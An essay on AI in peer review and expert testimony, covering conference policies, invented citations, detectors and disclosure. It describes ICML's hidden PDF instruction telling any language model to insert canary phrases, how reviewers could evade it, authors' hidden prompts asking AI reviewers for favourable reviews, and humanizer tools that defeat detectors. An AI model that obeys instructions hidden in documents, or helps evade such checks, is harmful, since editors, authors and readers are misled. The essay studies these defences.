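ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for whatever they posted. In response to the outcry, ICLR said it would use detectors to pick out suspicious papers and reviews for area chairs to examine. Because detectors make mistakes, the organisers would reject a suspect paper only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

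Requiring evidence protects people from a detector's errors, but it also lets reviewers go unpunished for AI-written reviews that have no substance. Such a review might consist of praise for the writing, a request for two more experiments and a question about whether the method would work on larger models. It may contain no false statements, and nobody can prove from the text that the reviewer hadn't read the paper.

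### ICML's two policies

Before reviewing began, ICML tried to settle whether reviewers could use AI. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers. In the survey that tested rules close to the final ones, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban when answering as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed AI. When answering as authors, roughly half would insist on reviewers who did not use it. Only 74 of the 500 people asked had replied, so these figures are rough, but no single rule would have satisfied everyone.

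The organisers therefore wrote two. ICML sets out what each allows:

| Use of a language model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| AI built into a web search or spellchecker | Tolerated | Allowed |
| Explaining a concept in the paper | Banned | Allowed |
| Finding related research | Banned | Allowed |
| Polishing a review the reviewer has written | Banned | Allowed |
| Summarising the paper | Banned | Banned |
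| Suggesting strengths, weaknesses or questions | Banned | Banned |
| Writing the review | Banned | Banned |

Authors could require Policy A for their papers, but if they also reviewed, they had to be willing to follow it themselves. Reviewers stated a preference, and the conference then assigned each of them a policy. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. Policy B separates wording from judgment much as the English proposals for expert witnesses do, but it is more specific and bans summaries.

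### Catching reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

To enforce Policy A, ICML's organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit the phrases too. Most of the models the organisers tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

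*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers working under Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers were among those caught. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for these papers, some for more than one, and the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. ICML removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the trap had caught more than half of their reviews.

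To avoid false accusations, a person read every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. ICML put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A, across the whole conference, at one in 10,000.

The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If an honest review happens to contain five phrases from the list, the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about one in 1.4 billion. This doesn't depend on the reviewer's style, so someone who writes stiff, formal English is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else. An AI-text detector can't guarantee this, because it judges the style itself.

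The organisers admit that the trap misses many cases. Reviewers could remove the instruction or reword the output, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and it is not comparable with Pangram's 21%, which comes from another conference with different rules. The trap also doesn't show whether a reviewer let the model do everything or just wanted help with wording. ICML didn't need to know which, because Policy A banned both and these reviewers had agreed to it. Like the New South Wales rule for expert witnesses, Policy A made it possible to prove a breach without proving that the work was bad.

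Rejecting the papers is harder to justify, because co-authors who had nothing to do with the review also lost their submission. The organisers could have banned the individual reviewers from future conferences instead, although that would have deterred them less. A conference also can't easily fine a volunteer the way a judge can fine a lawyer.

Some authors have planted hidden text in their papers instructing AI reviewers to be favourable, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes.

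### A trial of AI feedback to reviewers

The best evidence that AI can help with peer review comes from ICLR 2025, where Thakkar's team used it to comment on reviews written by people. Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would be selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, five linked copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Other AI checks blocked feedback that was badly formatted or merely repeated the review. The reviewer could ignore the suggestions, and neither the authors nor the area chairs saw them.

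The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because the system sent nothing on 2,692 selected reviews that it rated as good enough already. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews, which is still more than twice the control rate.

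| Outcome | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in the review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (not a significant difference) |

The differences in length are statistically significant but small, and longer reviews aren't necessarily better. To measure quality, the team showed two AI researchers 100 reviews before and after revision, without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the team had picked reviews whose writers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result shows that people who took the advice wrote clearer reviews, but it provides little information about the three quarters of recipients who made no revision.

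Nobody measured whether the revised reviews were more accurate. In one of the team's examples, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the model Llama, and the system pointed out that the paper already had a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is more specific, but the reviewer may also have wanted to avoid admitting that they had missed the table.

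Even so, this is a much safer use of a language model than drafting. The reviewer commits to an opinion before seeing the model's suggestions, and a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to dismiss it. Expert witnesses could use a similar system to find vague passages in a finished report, provided they kept the record.

### How AI reviewers compare with people

Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared the faults GPT-4 found when reviewing papers by itself with those found by human reviewers. For ICLR papers, an average of 39.23% of points overlapped between GPT-4 and a human reviewer, compared with 35.25% between two human reviewers. For papers in Nature journals, the figures were 30.85% and 28.58%. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones are probably better at finding technical errors.

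This result is weaker evidence of GPT-4's reviewing ability than it seems, because two human reviewers share few points. Some of that disagreement is useful, since an editor picks reviewers with different knowledge so that one will notice what another misses. A model could match the average overlap by always making the obvious criticisms and never spotting the fatal error that only one specialist would recognise. Overlap also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model and a person can make the same mistaken criticism.

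Newer models still tend to be lenient. In a test on 763 biotechnology preprints and 12 grant proposals, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus wrote substantial comments on experimental design and statistics, but their reviews were generally more favourable than those of human reviewers. They also requested additional citations less often. An editor could correct for uniform leniency by raising the pass mark, but not if only some papers had an AI reviewer.

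A stronger test would be to plant known errors in papers and count how many each kind of reviewer finds. ICML may provide a different kind of useful evidence, because its rules allowed the organisers to randomly assign some reviewers to Policy A or B and compare the results. Random assignment would show how permitting AI affects scores while avoiding the differences between reviewers that weaken Pangram's comparison.

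### Invented references that passed review

Reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 had instructions to flag invented references. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection, then scanned 4,841 accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 faulty citations in just over 50 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers.

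Some of these errors were obvious. One reference named its authors as "Firstname Lastname", another credited a real article to John Doe and Jane Smith, and several gave preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". The reviewers evidently hadn't read through the references, because anyone who had would have noticed these errors.

The NeurIPS board replied that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, and that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the citation. That probably explains some entries on GPTZero's list, such as one that has the title of a real article on predicting clicks under the names of two researchers famous for other work. But it can't easily explain the many entries in which neither the title nor the authors match anything. GPTZero has a product to sell, and Goldman reports that ICLR has hired it to check future submissions.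 However, anyone can check these findings by looking up the references, which isn't possible with a detector's verdict on style.

Biomedical journals have the same problem. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, became interested in it after a chatbot that was polishing his commentary inserted a false reference. He told Lin (2026), in the Chinese newspaper interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the citations and missed it, and that the journal's editor caught it.

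His team then audited about 2.5 million open-access papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were false.

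Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reported far higher numbers. They checked 111 million references in three preprint collections and a sample of journal papers for titles that matched nothing in the main databases. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections.

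Zhao estimates that about one reference in 370 in biomedical journal papers was false in August 2025. Topaz's rate for the end of that year works out at roughly one in 7,700, some 20 times lower, although both teams used the same archive. Much of the difference may arise because Topaz's team checked only references with a standard identifier, which invented sources often lack. Practical Neurology notes that the team also measured how many of the references it flagged were false (91%), but not how many false references it missed. Its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate would be too high if something besides AI has made references harder to match since 2022, but it also leaves out references that give real titles with invented authors.

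False references are so rare that small errors in the counting method can easily overwhelm the true count. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were false. The corrected version, which took the references from the source files, put the figure at about 0.14%. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30. Even so, the confirmed number at one conference, SIGCSE TS, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

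Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao's team followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's audit identified, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that two editors of a higher education journal published an editorial on academic freedom containing several fake references, and that the publisher is investigating.

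The trend may already be reversing. Zhao's data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026. By late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Better models and automatic checks could plausibly achieve that, but they would do less to prevent real papers from being cited for claims they don't contain, which none of these counts included.

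### What journals and funders require

Funders and journals first treated AI reviewing mainly as a confidentiality problem. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, because uploading an application discloses it to an outsider. The National Science Foundation told its reviewers in December 2023 not to put proposals into AI tools it had not approved. In 2024 UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, banned assessors from using generative AI.

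Major journals took similar positions. Science told reviewers not to use AI to write their reviews, again citing confidentiality. Nature's publisher asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, and to declare in the report any AI tool that had supported their evaluation.

Confidentiality is a reasonable concern because a grant application may describe an experiment that a rival could run first, and an unpublished paper may contain patient data or an unpatented invention. The concern is weaker for ICLR, which posts submissions online while reviewers are still reading them. ICML's Policy B addresses it by allowing only tools that don't train on the user's data and that limit how long they keep it. The organisers call this definition an oversimplification and admit that they can't realistically enforce it.

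Confidentiality is also the wrong basis for a complete ban, because a reviewer can run a model on a local computer without disclosing anything, and the model could still supply the whole opinion. A journal that wants the specialist's own judgment needs to require it separately, as ICML did when it banned reviewers from asking models for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, even on private systems.

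Rules for authors have become much harsher. Yue (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, describes several that Chinese journals and a preprint platform announced in October 2026. The engineering journal 科学技术与工程 (Science Technology and Engineering) counts it as misconduct to invent a reference, deliberately misrepresent the content of a real one, or pad the list with works the authors haven't read. It will retract published papers that contain forged references and bar all their authors for three to five years, or permanently. In serious cases, it will also tell the authors' employers and funders.

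Punishing authors for misrepresenting sources, as well as for inventing them, is an improvement because it gives them a reason to read what they cite. But the journal will struggle to prove that somebody hasn't read a paper. Barring every author also repeats the problem with ICML's rejections, especially in medicine, where a statistician may have contributed one table and never seen the reference list. A journal could instead ask authors to name who checked the references, and start with that person if one is false.

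## What citation checks, detectors and records of AI use can find

Anyone who signs for an expert's references has to decide how many of them to look up. Suppose a report has 60 references and a language model invented two of them. If a paralegal looks up ten at random, the chance of finding at least one false reference is

1 − (50 × 49) / (60 × 59) ≈ 0.31

For a 95% chance of finding at least one false reference, the paralegal would have to look up 47 of the 60, and might as well check them all, which would take three hours at three minutes each. A small sample can expose a mass-produced objection full of false sources, but an expert report needs the full check, because the court in Kohls excluded Jeff Hancock's declaration over three faulty references.

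### Looking up references automatically

Software can do much of this work, though it raises many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models and database tools on 1,119 real and faulty references, mostly to machine learning papers. The last column below applies the error rates from that test to the 60-reference report.

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | References flagged out of 60 |
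|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | About 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | About 11 |
| GPT-5.1, with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | About 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | About 43 |
| Database program, then Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | About 4 |

GPT-5.1 did badly with database searches because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and real papers are often missing from at least one database. The two-stage method in the last row avoids this mistake, but Kim and colleagues developed its database program alongside the test and treat the result as an upper bound.

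Whole documents are harder to check, partly because software must first extract the references from a PDF. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on three documents with 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. Expert reports would probably produce more false alarms, because they cite industry standards, service records and court files that scholarly databases don't contain.

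A law firm can rule out a false alarm in three minutes, so a tool that flags 11 references out of 60 is still useful. False alarms are a much bigger problem for a conference with thousands of papers. If 2% of references are faulty, only one in six flags is correct even with the most precise independent tool that Kim and colleagues tested.

Anyone who looks up the flagged references should compare the authors as well as the title. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 false citations from accepted NeurIPS papers, mostly because the authors didn't match. The six it missed each resembled a real paper in both title and authors. In Concord, the lawyers opened the right article but didn't notice that the citation named the wrong authors.

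### Reading what the source says

A support check will find errors even in reports written without AI. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 claims with their cited sources. They estimated that 16.9% of the claims misrepresented the source, including 8.0% that did so seriously. The claims date from 1984 to 2022, so ChatGPT can't be responsible. If an expert's 60 citations were equally unreliable, about ten would be wrong, including five that were seriously wrong. The rate varied a lot between studies and may differ in expert reports, but an unsupported citation is weak evidence that the expert used AI.

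AI drafting may make the problem worse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an earlier test of GPT-4o with web search, in which the sources failed to support about 30% of the model's individual statements. GPT-4o is an old model, and the two studies measured different things, so the gap between 30% and 17% is only suggestive.

Brewster warns that asking an AI tool to double-check AI-written testimony may be circular. That objection is fair if the model relies on memory, but less so if it can read the source. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, gave eight models a sentence and the passage it cited. They report scores of 92 to 97 for telling correct citations from incorrect ones, on a scale where 100 means no missed errors and no false alarms. These scores look too high, because they average the scores for correct and incorrect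 citations, and the paper elsewhere puts the score for correct ones at 78 to 86, which would cap the average at 93.

The test was also fairly easy. In about 30% of the examples, the passage did not support the claim at all, and researchers had created the errors on purpose. The models were much worse at identifying subtle faults. They scored 28 to 53 on claims that stretched a specific finding into a general one, and 19 to 43 on claims that the passage only partly supported. These scores include cases where a model noticed an error but mislabelled it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) used a deliberately difficult set in which 98% of the links worked but only 18% of the claims had support. Eight models scored 65 to 75 at judging support, and none was clearly best.

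Experts could make it much easier to check whether a source supports their claim by attaching the page they rely on and highlighting the passage. The reader, human or AI, then only has to compare the passage with the claim. The page may still leave out a caveat that appears later in the paper, so another specialist should read in full the few sources that could change the conclusion.

### Detecting AI-written prose

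AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that the commercial detector Pangram had near-zero error rates, while open-source tools mistook up to 78% of human text for AI. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people wrote before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when the models had five samples of a scientist's work to imitate, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of that output. An expert could easily give a model their own past reports to imitate in the same way.

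Detectors also flag writing that people have only polished with AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. The team then ran the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software designed to evade detection, and the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. An expert who openly uses AI for wording is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the report and then disguises it.

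Poor detectors pose a particular risk to experts writing in a second language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on pre-ChatGPT manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company, where one of the paper's authors works. One detector flagged none of the unedited manuscripts as AI-written, and another flagged all of them. Human editing raised the false alarm rate of some detectors and lowered it for others. The study did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so it gives more reason to distrust free tools than commercial ones.

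The value of a flag also depends on how common AI-written reports are. If a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and b is the share of reports that AI wrote, then

P(AI wrote it, given a flag) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.01(1 − b))

If AI wrote 20% of reports, about 96% of flagged reports would be AI-written. If it wrote 2%, 1,000 reports would produce 18 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so about 65% of flagged reports would be AI-written. Nobody knows what share of expert reports AI writes.

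False flags are becoming a smaller worry with the best detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, where one of the authors works, did about equally well. At those rates, a flag would be right more than 99% of the time even if AI wrote only 2% of reports. However, the team did not test expert reports, and Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram considered human. At that false alarm rate, a flag would be right about 80% of the time.

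A detector can correctly flag a report as AI-written without identifying an error in it, since the expert may have reached a sound opinion before asking ChatGPT to write it up. It also wouldn't flag a source that an expert invented and wrote up by hand. A flag is therefore most useful as a reason to ask questions, as a lawyer's hunch was in the 3M case.

Some models can now estimate whether a person or a model supplied the ideas in a text, which is closer to what a court needs to know. On a small sample, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 judged the source of the ideas correctly 97% of the time. When people had put a model's ideas into their own words, it was right 98% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. Those texts came from a collection of stories. An engineer and a model might both reach the obvious explanation for a cracked weld,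 so the method may be much less accurate on technical opinions.

### Whether people admit to using AI

Courts that require AI-use statements depend on experts to answer honestly, and disclosure has been rare in academic publishing. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. They searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 with a disclosure that AI was used for writing, about 0.1%. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. The search covered only the methods and acknowledgments sections. The disclosure rate was rising, but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025.

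Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Both conferences had disclosure policies, and their authors are unusually familiar with AI. But 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones did not say that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. In a survey of 109 researchers, respondents cared more about AI that had proposed hypotheses or generated data. Polishing may be the most common use, or authors may prefer to mention harmless uses.

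People who use AI have some reason to be reluctant to disclose it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which investors trusted firms 18% less after the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Even people who often used AI reacted this way. A related University of Arizona article adds that trust falls further if someone else exposes the AI use.

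As a rough illustration, suppose an expert who discloses AI use loses a fifth of the reader's trust, and one who hides it and is found out loses all of that trust. An expert who cares only about being trusted would then hide AI use whenever the chance of being found out is below one in five. Lawyers can raise that chance by asking every expert about AI under oath.

Readers of research may be more forgiving. *LLM or Human?* (2026) tested reactions to research abstracts with different levels of AI involvement. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, people rated human-written abstracts edited by AI as the clearest, and abstracts written entirely by AI as the worst for quality and trust. Disclosure eased suspicion about who had written the text. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI reviewers, which did not mark papers down for disclosing AI assistance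 but all penalised papers that said AI had done all the work. A careful expert may therefore be better served by a precise statement of how AI was used than by a vague one that lets readers assume the worst.

### Keeping the prompts

A prompt log can show things that an expert would leave out of a statement, as it did in the 3M case. But an expert can ask damaging questions from a second account, so a log without them is weaker evidence than a log that contains them.

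Logs also contain other people's confidential information. A doctor's log may include a patient's history, and an expert who uses one account for everything may mix several clients' cases with private questions about a divorce. Using a separate account for each case would prevent most of this. Removing names protects people less than it used to, at least in peer review. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous ICML reviews from the text alone.

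Legal privilege is a harder problem, because an expert may paste a lawyer's confidential letter or an early draft into a prompt. English courts already have a workable rule for lawyers' instructions to experts. The expert summarises them in the report, and the judge normally orders the documents produced only if there is reason to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete. Courts could treat prompts the same way, with the judge reading disputed passages privately. The expert would have to keep the whole log from the start, since nobody can check later whether a deleted prompt was harmless.

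### Questioning the expert and repeating the work

Cross-examination can show that an expert doesn't understand their own method, even when every source is real. In Jackson v. Nuvasive, a 2025 patent case that Willkie describes, a damages expert relied on two commercial tools. He couldn't explain how one calculated its score for a patent's importance, and that tool seemed to have listed the wrong owner for the patents in dispute. He understood the other tool but didn't say why he had given its inputs equal weight. The judge excluded his testimony. An expert therefore needs to be able to justify a tool's settings as well as describe how it works.

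In a 2008 experiment with mock jurors, the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera varied the quality of one expert's research and whether an opposing expert criticised it. The criticism made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but did not help them tell sound research from flawed. Jurors who hear that an expert used AI might likewise discount a careful expert as heavily as a careless one.

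A judge can avoid some of this by appointing a neutral expert. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about a fifth of the US federal judges who replied had ever appointed one, and the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. That influence makes an appointed expert's use of AI especially important, because neither side may have an equally trusted witness who can contradict a mistake.

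Judges in Australia and England can also question both sides' experts together, usually after the experts have met and listed their disagreements. This suits AI-assisted reports well because an expert who merely signed a generated opinion would have to discuss it, without the software, with a specialist who knows the subject. It works less well when one expert is a better talker, and it requires both sides to have hired an expert.

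Repeating the work is the best test of a calculation like the one in Weber, provided the expert hands over the data and code. It is much less useful for testing a judgment, such as whether a technician met the standard of care.

The other side can also use a language model to look for errors, which is probably the most promising use of AI in checking experts. A lawyer could give a model the report and the underlying records, ask which records contradict the report, and have a person read each one. Dismissing a false alarm would take a few minutes, and the search might reveal evidence that the expert had left out. Brewster suggests having a second expert verify a report before a party submits it, but that doubles the cost, and the second expert may misuse AI too. A model would be far cheaper, which would help a litigant who can't afford any expert, though the litigant may struggle to tell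 a serious criticism from a trivial one.

Direct evidence about how judges and jurors treat AI-assisted expert evidence is hard to find. The participants in the Arizona experiments were investors and clients, and individual rulings show only how one judge reacted to a particular report. Researchers could give mock jurors either a sound report or a flawed one, and tell only some of them that AI had helped to write it. This would test whether knowing about the AI help made jurors better at telling sound reports from flawed ones, or only made them trust both less.

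The table sets each safeguard against the four ways a report can fail. The last column lists evidence that is still missing.

| Safeguard | False or misused sources | Unexplained method | Conclusion chosen in advance | Opinion not the expert's own | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Catches most invented sources, not misused ones | No | No | No | Accuracy on expert reports |
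| Support check | Catches misused sources, if the reader knows the field | No | Rarely | No | How well AI checkers find real errors outside machine learning |
| AI-text detector | No | No | No | Gives a reason to ask | Accuracy on expert reports, especially for the source of the ideas |
| AI-use statement | No | Shows where to look | Only if the expert admits it | Only if the expert admits it | How many experts answer truthfully |
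| Prompt log | May show how a source got in | Partly | Yes, if complete | Partly | How often experts keep complete logs |
| Cross-examination | Sometimes | Yes, with preparation | Sometimes | Often | Whether it helps jurors judge AI-assisted reports |
| Neutral expert, or experts questioned together | Sometimes | Yes | Supplies a second view | Often, when the experts meet | Any test on AI-assisted reports |
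| Repeating the work | No | Yes, with data and code | Partly | No | How often opponents get enough material to do it |
| AI review by the other side | Partly | Partly | May find omitted evidence | No | Any measured trial in litigation |
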